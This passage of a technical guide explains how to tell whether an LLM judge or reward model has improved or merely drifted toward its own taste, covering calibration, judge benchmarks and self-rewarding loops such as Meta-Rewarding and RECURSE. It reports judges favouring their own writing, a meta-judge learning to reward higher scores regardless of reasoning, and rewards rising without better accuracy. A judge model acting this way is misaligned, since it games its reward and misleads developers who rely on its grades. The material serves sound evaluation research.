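The reweighting cut the Gemma model's estimated taste by about two-thirds and slightly reduced its skill. Its accuracy rose sharply on the hard pairs but did not change on average, so neither figure alone would have revealed what happened. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still reports RM-Bench accuracy averaged over the difficulty levels, which would hide a shift like this. The newer Skywork model, by contrast, is more skilled and less swayed by its own taste than the older one.

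These estimates are rough because they treat all the pairs in a set as equally difficult. Accuracy on the normal pairs is a useful check, since taste shouldn't affect it. It fell by 1.5 points for the Gemma model, which also suggests a small loss of skill. As with the attribute weights, less noise raises both estimates, so a developer should also look at the ratio of taste to skill.

### A large gain on adversarial pairs

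*VERA* (October 2026) shows how far training can move a judge on these pairs. Xu, Razak and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on a public collection of judgments, then updated them in five rounds with people's votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The method uses the judge's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to be correct. It corrects a mistake more strongly when this estimate is low, and it repeats examples on which the estimate and the outcome disagreed.

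The comparison judges had the same starting point. One had no further training, and the other trained on the Arena votes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method. The 14B judges scored as follows, averaged over three runs:

| Test | Starting judge | DPO | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 54.95% | 57.05% | 70.18% |
| JudgeBench, objective correctness | 60.20% | 60.46% | 62.08% |
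| RewardBench 2, factual questions | 50.49% | 49.65% | 56.39% |
| RewardBench 2, safety questions | 81.09% | 75.27% | 57.29% |

On LLMBar, VERA beat the stronger baseline by 13.1 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 23%. On JudgeBench the margin was 1.6 points, not much more than the variation between runs. With the 8B judges, the margins were 5.3 points on LLMBar and 0.2 points on JudgeBench.

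A large gain on adversarial pairs with only a small gain on objective correctness suggests that the updates weakened the judge's taste for polish more than they improved its ability to find errors. The gain on factual questions suggests that its skill improved somewhat too. Xu and colleagues report results for LLMBar's adversarial subsets but not its natural pairs, so we lack the matching control set needed to determine how much each change contributed.

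The loss on safety questions shows the risk of relying on one kind of pair. Before the updates, the judge did relatively well on safety items whose better answer refused the request, but afterwards it did relatively badly. A refusal often looks less helpful than an answer that complies, so the judge may have lost one taste and gained another. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that repeated training on difficult ties caused the loss, but they haven't tested this. A short round of extra training on selected examples brought a 14B judge's accuracy on held-out safety questions from 54.0% back to 78.6%, but lowered its score on a test of agreement with people by 2.0 points.

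### Getting a probability from a judge

Accuracy shows which answer a judge picks, and confidence shows how strongly. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three ways to measure confidence:

- **Ask for it.** The judge gives a verdict and a percentage.
- **Repeat the question.** The judge grades the pair ten times with some randomness in its sampling. If it picks A eight times, its confidence in A is 80%.
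- **Read the probabilities of the verdict.** Before it writes "A" or "B", the model gives each letter a raw score, or logit. The probability of A is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give 88%.

In each case, the developer should average over both orders, as in the matched-proxy test. A judge that always picks the first answer then has a confidence of 50%, which is appropriate. The third method suits judges that answer without reasoning first. A judge that reasons first has often reached its verdict before it writes the letter, so the letter's probability is close to 100% and repeated runs are more informative.

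A judge's stated confidence can be nearly useless on adversarial pairs. Xu and colleagues measured how often a judge's confidence was higher on a right verdict than on a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 8B starting judge on LLMBar, the figure was 0.466 for stated confidence and 0.576 for the model's probabilities. An estimate from the model's internal activity reached 0.745, but it needed labelled LLMBar verdicts, and the researchers chose the best-scoring layer using the same data, which inflates the result. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also estimates confidence from internal activity, using linear classifiers.

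### Measuring calibration

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its verdicts at 80% confidence are correct. The simplest measure of calibration is overconfidence, mean confidence minus accuracy. It can miss errors that cancel out, such as when the judge is too confident on some pairs and too cautious on others.

Expected calibration error avoids this. The developer groups the verdicts by confidence and finds the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a judge reports 90% confidence on 60 pairs and gets 80% of them right, and reports 60% confidence on 40 pairs and gets 55% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

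Calibration error has two weaknesses. Its value depends on how the developer groups the pairs, especially when there are few of them. A judge also gets a perfect score if it gives its average accuracy as its confidence on every pair, although that confidence can't help anyone decide which verdicts to trust. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, therefore treat the Brier score as a primary measure and calibration error as a secondary one.

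The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in a verdict and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right verdict scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81. Reporting 50% every time gives 0.25.

Studies have found that many judges are overconfident. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench in 2025. GPT-4o, an older model by then, was right on 49.7% of pairs. Its calibration error was 39 points when confidence was taken from its own statements, 47 when taken from repeated questions and 45 when taken from the verdict's probabilities. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was right on 76.9%, with an error of 12 points for stated confidence. Some of the worst figures may have a cause other than overconfidence. Mistral Nemo's accuracy was only 20.3% on a choice between two answers, which suggests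 that the scoring counted more than wrong choices as errors, such as verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped.

The same results show that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a better (lower) score than GPT-4.1, 0.26 compared with 0.29, but it was right on 39.4% of pairs while GPT-4.1 was right on 63.1%.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer tests two checkpoints of a judge on matched adversarial and control pairs. For simplicity, each checkpoint's confidence is the same on every pair in a set.

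| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial pairs** | | |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 88% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 43 points |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| **Control pairs** | | |
| Accuracy | 96% | 98% |
| Mean confidence | 96% | 98% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The new judge has drifted toward its own taste. On the adversarial pairs, it is wrong more often and more confident than before. Its overconfidence has grown by 33 points on those pairs and stayed flat on the control pairs. By the formula above, its estimated skill is nearly unchanged (1.00 before and 0.96 after), but its estimated taste has risen from 0.75 to 1.09.

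On a test set with one adversarial pair for every nine control pairs, the drift would again look like a small improvement, because overall accuracy would rise from 92.4% to 92.7%. Overall overconfidence would rise only from 1.0 to 4.3 points.

The pattern would be different if the new judge had only become noisier. Doubling the old judge's noise would lower its accuracy from 60% to 55% on adversarial pairs and from 96% to 81% on control pairs. A well-calibrated judge would also become less confident on both sets.

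### Why calibration doesn't settle the matter

A developer can fix a judge's calibration without improving any of its verdicts. Suppose the developer lowers the new judge's confidence on adversarial pairs from 88% to 45% after it has judged them. Its overconfidence disappears and its Brier score falls from 0.43 to 0.25, but it still picks the wrong answer in 55% of the pairs.

Developers usually apply one formula to all verdicts. Temperature scaling, for example, converts a probability to log-odds, divides the log-odds by a constant and converts the result back to a probability. With a constant of 2, 88% becomes 73%. A probability above 50% stays above 50%, so the judge's choice never changes. Afrin and Shihab also prove that rescaling the confidences without changing their order doesn't change how well they separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

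Rescaling may not even repair calibration on new material. Afrin and Shihab fitted rescaling formulas on one type of task and applied them to another, in 1,176 combinations of judge, tasks and source of answers. Platt scaling, a common formula, made calibration worse in 34% of cases when fitted on the original task. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task made it worse in 9%. Better calibration on a developer's usual test pairs is therefore weak evidence that calibration is also better on adversarial pairs.

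A judge can also be overconfident about everything, which is a fault but not drift. Comparing its overconfidence on adversarial and control pairs helps distinguish the two, but the difference can grow even when the judge's preferences stay the same. Suppose the old judge in the example starts to report 99% confidence on every pair and changes none of its verdicts. It is then overconfident by 39 points on adversarial pairs but only 3 on control pairs, where it is right 96% of the time and so can't be overconfident by more than 4. The difference between the sets has grown from 10 to 36 points.

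The developer should therefore compare accuracy on the two sets first and use confidence to interpret any change. If accuracy falls only on adversarial pairs while confidence on them rises, taste is the likely cause. If accuracy stays the same and only confidence rises, the judge needs recalibrating.

### When a judge learns the test

Adversarial pairs lose their value once a judge has trained on similar ones, because it can learn to recognize how such pairs are constructed instead of learning the grading standard. Some sets also contain unintended cues to the better answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the better answer often puts its result in a box while the worse one puts it after the heading "Answer". A judge could score well on those pairs without checking any mathematics.

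A judge can also develop the opposite taste and favour the plain answer whether or not it is right. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, in the table above, was more accurate on RM-Bench's hard pairs than on its easy ones. A test on the hard pairs alone would have ranked it first among the 20 leading models that Liu and colleagues list, even though its estimated skill was low.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same problem in newer reward models. For each grade-school mathematics question, they compared a wrong answer with a right answer of similar length, then with a wordier version of the same right answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the wordy right ones 477. An older model was more accurate when the right answer was wordy. Several newer models were less accurate, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had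 chosen the training data to remove a preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

Training against a taste can reduce it without overshooting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), training on pairs that differed in length, jargon or vagueness reduced a model's measured lean toward long answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% measured for people. The model's average score on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%, so a developer who watched that score alone would have missed most of the change.

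Control pairs expose a reverse taste, because a judge that always picks the plain answer gets them wrong. They don't expose a giveaway that appears in both sets, or a new taste that neither set covers. To catch these, the developer needs at least one kind of pair that wasn't used in training, and a new kind each time the old one becomes familiar. If the training pairs varied length and formatting, the new ones could vary tone or the author of the wrong answer. They could also make the right answer sound unsure. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the right answers, the accuracy of the five reward models they tested fell by 22.6% on average.

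## Choosing and reading benchmarks for judges

Writing new test pairs takes time, so many developers use a judge benchmark, a public set of questions, answers and labels for testing judges. Benchmarks usually also include other judges' scores for comparison. A benchmark score measures only agreement with the labels, so what a rise in the score means depends on where the labels came from.

### Where the labels come from

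If a benchmark's labels record which answers people preferred, a rising score means that the judge agrees with people more, including on matters of taste. One half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), uses labels of this kind. That half contains 16,038 pairs of answers by 20 models, with votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users.

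*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) is a smaller and more detailed set, with 2,205 pairs in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Only one person labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, so we don't know how often human annotators would agree with each other, which is the level to compare a judge against. The best of 12 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the labels.

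Labels based on checkable answers don't depend on people's tastes. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a right answer with a wrong one, both taken from GPT-4o's repeated attempts at the same hard question. It has 350 pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The best judge in the paper's results, o3-mini, scored 80.9%. By September 2026, Kimi K3 matched 93.5% of the JudgeBench labels in Cao and colleagues' data. The other half of PPE also uses checkable answers, with 2,555 questions and 32 answers to each. The best reward model in its 2024 results picked the right answer in 69% of pairs.

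A judge's score on items with checkable answers can rise because the model has become better at solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of JudgeBench's questions and judged 56.6% of the response pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. A checkpoint that has become better at mathematics will probably score higher on such a benchmark, even if it is no better at grading essays.

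Expert rubrics are a less definite source of labels. A rubric describes what a good answer contains, but a person or, often, another model has to apply it to produce a label. If a model applies it, the label includes that model's errors, however good the rubric is.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, combine several of these sources. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, written by 20 models and some people. The labels come from different places in each part:

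- For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checks the answers.
- For mathematics, a majority vote among sampled answers proposes the labels, and people check every item.
- For factual questions, two language models must agree on whether an answer is accurate, with spot checks by people.
- For safety, GPT-4o applies rubrics, and people check every item.
- For the part called Focus, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question, so the label follows from how the researchers made them.
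- For questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, the researchers checked the labels by hand.

The average can hide which part has changed. In Malik and colleagues' results, the leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was ahead on mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%) but far behind on Focus (80.5% to 98.4%). A developer should read the parts separately and treat a gain on the factual questions with some caution if the judge may be related to a model that labelled them.

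The original *RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. It draws on older datasets, including LLMBar, and people verified many of its preference labels. Leading models now score above 90%.

### What a benchmark needs to separate skill from taste

Three conditions matter most in a benchmark for judges. The labels should be independent of the judge's model family, or shared errors will count as skill. The answers should come from many authors, including the judge itself, with results reported for each author. In some pairs, the correct answer should be the one that appeals less to the judge's taste, and the developer should be able to score these pairs separately.

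JudgeBench meets the first condition but deliberately fails the second. Tan and colleagues took both answers in each pair from the same model to keep differences in style from deciding the verdict. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of skill, but a judge that strongly favours its own writing can still score well, because it never has to choose between its own answer and another model's.

They also made 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, on which that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The method selects questions that the answering model sometimes gets wrong, so that model tends to find the pairs especially hard to judge. The drop isn't self-preference, since Claude wrote both answers in every pair. A developer who builds such pairs from only the new checkpoint's answers would put that checkpoint at a disadvantage.

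PPE comes closer to reporting results by the model that wrote each response. It calculates how often each of the 20 models beats each of the others, once according to the judge and once according to people. A judge that overrates one model would give that model too many wins. The published summary reduces the table of win rates to correlations, so a developer has to look at the individual rows to find this bias.

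PRIMEAPE has five models answer every question and reports how judges treat authors from their own family. Its measure is:

(judge's preference for the author − people's preference) − (control judges' preference − people's preference)

The controls are six judges from families other than the author's. Nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related author showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but underrated those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B underrated its own answers by 3.2 points.

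People's preference appears in both brackets, so it cancels out when both cover the same comparisons. The measure therefore compares the judge with the controls, and a judge that detects quality the controls miss would look biased. Since the human labels are public, a developer can also report the first bracket alone.

| Benchmark | Independent labels | Many authors, with results for each | Pairs that set taste against correctness |
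|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | Mostly | Several authors, no separate results | Yes, in the part that uses LLMBar |
| RewardBench 2 | In some parts | 20 models, no separate results | Partly, in Focus |
| JudgeBench | Yes | No, one author per pair | No |
| PPE, human votes | Yes | Yes, 20 models | Not marked |
| PPE, checkable answers | Yes | No, one author per pair | Not marked |
| PRIMEAPE | Yes | Five models per question, results for related judges | Not marked |

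No benchmark in the table meets all three conditions, and none can contain answers from a checkpoint newer than the benchmark itself. RM-Bench has the conflicting pairs, but almost all its answers come from one model. A developer can build a more suitable test set by having both checkpoints and several outside models answer questions from a benchmark with an answer key. The developer can then use the key to label each answer and pair right and wrong answers from different models.

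### How a score can rise without better judging

The simplest cause is leakage, where benchmark items or close variants of them appear in the training data. Tan and colleagues report accuracy of up to 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, and suspect leakage because one of the source datasets is widely used to train reward models. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench versions matched less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version, though the bunching of scores near the top of that version could also weaken the match.

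To check for leakage, a developer can build new items using the benchmark's own method. If the new checkpoint gains six points on the public items and one point on the new ones, most of the public gain probably won't carry over to other material.

Saturation makes small gains hard to interpret. A judge that scores 93.5% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs gets only about 23 wrong, and the 95% interval for its accuracy is about ±2.6 points. Wrong labels also limit what a good judge can score. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge gets 97%, and a judge that scores higher has matched some of the wrong labels.

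*RewardBench 2* leaves more room for improvement, partly because it offers four answers instead of two, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on *RewardBench*, but the extra wrong answers can lower scores even if the questions are no harder. If a judge prefers the right answer to any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it prefers the right answer to all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

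Style can also predict the label. PPE includes a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name suggests, favours the longer answer. It was right on only 31% of the pairs of code answers. If ties are rare, always choosing the shorter answer would score about 69%, higher than 14 of the 15 reward models and judges that Frick and colleagues tested on those pairs. A checkpoint that has started to prefer short code could therefore gain many points without detecting any bugs. Before trusting a gain, a developer should check how well length alone predicts the labels.

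The mix of labels can have a similar effect. In PRIMEAPE, 94.6% of the safety labels are ties, so a judge that called every safety comparison a tie would do very well on that criterion. Answering "tie" to everything matches 47.7% of all the labels, a higher share than five of the 12 judges matched. A baseline that always gives the most common label scored 66.0%, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it.

Mikhailov and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible labels. A label's F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with the share of the label's true cases that it finds. Gemini's macro-F1 was 49.4 and the baseline's was 28.3, so Gemini was a much better judge than its accuracy suggested.

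Under some scoring rules, a judge can score higher by becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate. JudgeBench shows each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. If a judge is right 80% of the time in each order and its errors in the two orders are independent, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If training makes it give the same verdict in both orders while its accuracy in each stays at 80%, it scores 80%. A judge that flips a coin for each verdict scores 25% on average, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is worse than chance.

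A developer who uses a benchmark to pick the best of many checkpoints, or to choose among prompts, may be picking a lucky result, as with any reused test set. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts, and the same judge ranked first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. They chose their main prompts using the test comparisons, and acknowledge that separate data would have been better.

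Published scores may not cover the same items either. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out RewardBench 2's questions with many right answers, uses 100 items from each remaining part to develop guidance for judges, and tests on the other 1,263. Its results are therefore not comparable with the full benchmark's average.

### Fresh items from a generator

A developer can avoid old public items by using a program that makes new ones. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, released such a generator in May 2026. It produces pairs of conversations about a reference document, one of which contains a single planted flaw:

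1. The program chooses one of seven flaws, such as contradicting an earlier turn or refusing a question that the document answers. It also chooses the turn in which the flaw should appear and a style for the user.
2. A language model plans and writes the two conversations separately. Both create a situation in which the flaw could occur, but only one assistant commits it.
3. Another model, which knows the intended flaw, checks that it appears only in the chosen turn and that the document supports every other factual claim.
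4. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

The last rule makes lucky guesses rare. In a five-turn conversation, a random answer would be right once in 2 × 5 × 7 = 70 tries. Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges on conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. The weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly.

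New items still depend on the models used to make them. The writing model sets the style of both conversations, which removes differences in authorship but may make the text more familiar to related models. The checking model can miss an unintended flaw, which makes the label less clear than it seems. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to find gaps in the list of flaws, but any weakness that both it and the researchers missed won't be tested.

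Tang and colleagues also remove the items that judges found hardest, because human checks and a separate training experiment showed that many were mislabeled. This is sensible for ranking judges but could hide drift. If all the judges share a taste that leads them to the wrong answer, the items that reveal it will be among the hardest. A developer looking for drift should have people check these items rather than discard them all.

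Fixed rules can replace the writing model for some tasks. *Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a correct answer to a biomedical question and damages it, for example by changing a number in a clinical calculation. A formula scores the damaged versions, and the scores determine each pair's label. The rules can also make a pair harder by choosing versions with similar scores. The paper's best trained judge was right on 69% of the hardest pairs and 90% of the easiest.

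No model's taste affects these labels, but the errors may look less natural than those a model would make. The judge had also trained on about 27,000 pairs made with the same rules, so some of its skill may come from recognising how the rules damage an answer.

### Whether a higher score means a more useful judge

Developers usually want a judge in order to choose answers or train models, and a judge's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it will choose answers better than how well it will train models. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests other than RewardBench 2. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

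They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest scorers did clearly worse because they came from a different line of models than the model being trained. Frick and colleagues found that among the best reward models, higher scores on *RewardBench* correlated with worse results after training.

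*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already questioned whether accuracy on a fixed set predicts such results. It may not, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), partly because accuracy counts every error as harmful, while different errors affect training differently.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) directly compares judges' accuracy with their usefulness. The researchers had each judge check answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria in two ways, by marking each criterion true or false and by scoring it from 0 to 10. They used the verdicts as rewards to train two small models, then tested those models on four sets of questions.

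| Judge | Accuracy when it gave scores instead of true or false | Tests on which scores produced the better trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

The likely reason is that scores produce fewer ties. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and the model being trained learns nothing when all eight receive the same reward. A slightly less accurate judge can therefore be more useful if it distinguishes more answers.

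The evidence is only suggestive. The gains were mostly small, and a fair coin would land heads at least seven times in eight flips about 3.5% of the time. Accuracy and usefulness also moved together in another experiment. When a judge graded all the criteria in one call instead of separately, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the trained model was better in only six of 16 comparisons.

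A judge can also be bad at picking the best answer even when its scores look good overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But most of that correlation came from recognising that some prompts had better answers than others. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

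The study measures usefulness as recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

Suppose four answers have a quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages about 0.74, so perfect selection would gain 0.16. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain, which would be about 0.03 in this example. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, not much better than guessing among four. It used only about 20 different scores, which left 67% of the pairs tied.

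When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring them, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised the figure for comparisons, and the benefit was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers. Still, GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many answers that it had given equal scores.

When comparing two checkpoints that give each answer a single score, the developer should subtract each question's average score from its scores, and its average label from its labels, before calculating a correlation. Otherwise, a new checkpoint that has only become better at recognising hard questions will look like a better judge of answers.

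### When a similar judge grades the result

Training a model with each checkpoint and comparing the results looks like the most direct test of usefulness. It fails if the final grader shares the judge's taste. In the simple model of a judge, the gain that a grader measures is the gain in quality plus the grader's taste weight times the gain in likeness. In this invented example, two checkpoints each train a copy of the same model, and a grader with the same taste and a weight of 0.5 compares the results:

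| | Gain in quality | Gain in likeness | Gain measured by the similar grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the old judge | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Trained with the new judge | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The new judge produced half the improvement in quality but appears more useful, because training with it gave the model a style that the grader scores highly.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that a judge's agreement with a reference judge on a fixed test set didn't reflect how useful the judge was for training. It also found that a trained model could score very well with that reference judge and another model judge without giving better answers.

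The study by Zhang and colleagues has the same weakness. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained models and was one of three models whose majority vote set the accuracy labels. It is also from the same family as one of the training judges. But shared taste probably doesn't fully explain their results. In a separate experiment, feedback from a Qwen judge improved models' answers more than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B in every comparison, even though the grader was from the GPT-OSS family.

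The half of PPE with checkable answers can test a judge's usefulness without a model as the final grader. Each checkpoint of the judge picks one of the 32 answers to a question, and the answer key or a program checks the choice. The developer can repeat this with 2, 4, 8 and 16 answers. A good judge should choose better as the number grows, but Frick and colleagues found that many reward models eventually chose worse on code, since a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge rates highly. If the new checkpoint starts choosing worse at a smaller number of answers than the old one, it has become easier to mislead, even if its benchmark score has risen.

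## Reading the measures together: judges trained on their own verdicts

A new checkpoint can do better on some of these measures and worse on others, so the developer has to read them together. The table below covers the five patterns that matter most for the decision. "Accuracy" means agreement with people or with an answer key, and "other models" excludes both checkpoints and their relatives.

| Pattern | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on adversarial pairs | Excess over matched proxies | Decision |
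|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | Rises | Rises | Level or falls | Adopt the new judge |
| Drift | Level, or rises slightly if the better answers suit the judge's taste | Falls | Rises | Keep the old judge |
| Both at once | Rises | Level, or falls slightly | Rises | Adopt only if any loss on adversarial pairs is within the agreed limit |
| Greater leniency | Level in comparisons, but more bad answers pass | Level | Level | Reset the pass mark and compare again |
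| No change beyond noise | Interval includes zero | Interval includes zero | Interval includes zero | Keep the old judge, or label more items |

Agreement with other model judges isn't in the table because it can rise with either improvement or drift.

A judge that improves and drifts at the same time is the hardest to recognise. Suppose the judge in the simple model starts with a taste weight of 0.3 and a noise of 1, and training halves the noise but raises the taste weight to 0.4. Accuracy rises from 95% to over 99% when the better answer is more like the judge's writing, and stays at 66% when the worse answer is. The matched-proxy test reveals the drift, though these accuracies alone suggest a harmless gain. If the proxy is no more like the judge's writing than the rival's answer is, the excess rises from 19 to 32 points, whereas it would have stayed at about 19 if only the noise had fallen.

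Whether such a judge is worth having depends on what it will grade. If it will grade only other companies' models, the benefit of lower noise may outweigh the harm from its stronger taste. If it will grade its own answers in another round of training, that taste will influence what the model learns next.

Researchers have published several loops in which the judge changes during training. None of the four below has results for every column of the table, so each fits more than one row.

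### Meta-Rewarding: closer to GPT-4, no closer to people

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the loop from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by training the model's judging as well as its writing. The model, Llama 3 8B, is now old, but the results are a good example of two kinds of agreement diverging.

In each round the model writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer 11 times on a 5-point scale. Then, as a "meta-judge", it takes the answer whose scores varied most, compares its own written judgments of that answer in pairs, and picks the one it considers more accurate. Training makes the winning judgments more likely. Only the first two of the four rounds trained the judge in this way. The last two trained only the writing, although the model uses the same parameters for both.

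The researchers tested each judge in three ways. In the first test, the judge scored seven answers by the original Llama model, and GPT-4 compared the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one. In the second, GPT-4 labelled a fixed set of 170 pairs of answers by the original model. The third used people's rankings of held-out Open Assistant answers. The GPT-4 figures below exclude pairs that the judge scored as ties.

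| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 on pairs the judge picked | Agreement with GPT-4 on fixed pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.03% | 56.49% | 62.81% |
| After training on judging examples | 73.51% | 51.79% | 63.20% |
| Round 1 | 68.75% | 57.23% | 57.73% |
| Round 2 | 72.34% | 56.58% | 66.64% |
| Round 3 | 76.80% | 61.24% | 63.35% |
| Round 4 | 79.33% | 59.54% | 62.96% |
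| Round 4, without judge training | 78.42% | 53.12% | 61.48% |

Agreement with GPT-4 on the pairs that each judge picked rose by 18.3 points, but 12.5 of those points came before the loop started, when the researchers trained the model on judging examples from Yuan and colleagues. The comparison run, which trained only the model's writing, reached 78.42%, so the meta-judge added less than a point to the final figure.

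The test also uses different pairs for each checkpoint. A judge can raise its score by picking pairs with a more obvious difference, without grading any individual pair better. For example, if GPT-4 likes long answers and the judge increasingly ranks the longest answer first and the shortest last, they will agree more often. On the 170 fixed pairs, agreement rose by only 3.1 points between the original model and round 4. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for that change would be wider than ±10 points.

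Agreement with people rose by 3.8 points up to round 2 and then fell by almost as much. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the fall to the model's own answers becoming less like the human-written ones in this test as training went on. The comparison run, which had no judge training, gives this some support, since its agreement also peaked in round 2 and fell in round 3. But the test had only 190 prompts and 580 answers, or roughly 600 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the interval would be about ±5 points, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

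The evidence of greater leniency is much clearer. The judge's average score for the original model's answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. Better writing can't explain the rise, because the same model wrote all of those answers. The meta-judge probably caused it. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63.04% of the time in the first round and 97.68% in the second, so training rewarded higher scores almost regardless of the reasoning behind them. When the scores were equal, the rate at which it chose the judgment shown first rose from 47.79% to 87.75%. The researchers say these biases held back further progress in round 3.

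Apart from the leniency, the data are consistent with drift. A judge that moved toward a taste it shares with GPT-4 would agree with GPT-4 more often, especially on pairs it picked itself, but would not agree more often with people. The researchers also acknowledge that the judge improved little at judging answers the model hadn't written.

The data don't prove drift, because the GPT-4 tests used GPT-4's labels on model-written answers, while the human test used people's labels on human-written answers. The judge may have become better at grading model-written answers, which would raise its agreement with GPT-4, without becoming better at grading human-written ones. That would be a narrow skill rather than a bias. Human labels on several hundred pairs of model-written answers would help to distinguish this from drift. The study also lacks adversarial pairs and matched proxies.

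### RECURSE: a judge that marks its own reasoning

Two years later, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, trained a judge entirely on marks that it gave itself. They used human labels only to decide when to stop. The loop works as follows:

1. The judge reads a question, an answer and a list of criteria. It explains whether the answer meets each criterion and gives a YES or NO for each.
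2. It repeats this eight times for the same answer.
3. A copy of the judge, called the checker, reads each judgment and marks it. The mark is the only reward.
4. Training makes the judgments with above-average marks more likely. The checker then receives the judge's new parameters.

A pool of 16 models wrote the answers, so the judge trained on its opinion of its own reasoning, whereas Meta-Rewarding trains a model mainly on its opinion of its own writing.

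In an early design, the checker also answered YES or NO, once for each criterion, to say whether the judge had decided correctly. The reward was the share of YES answers. In the final design, the checker gives each judgment a single mark from 0 to 4. Between steps 10 and 100, the two designs produced these changes on a test set of hard criteria:

| Checker's format | Judge's share of YES verdicts | Reward | Judge's accuracy |
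|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 0.730 to 0.791 | 0.465 to 0.698 | 0.729 to 0.730 |
| Mark from 0 to 4 | 0.707 to 0.695 | 0.484 to 0.656 | 0.724 to 0.787 |

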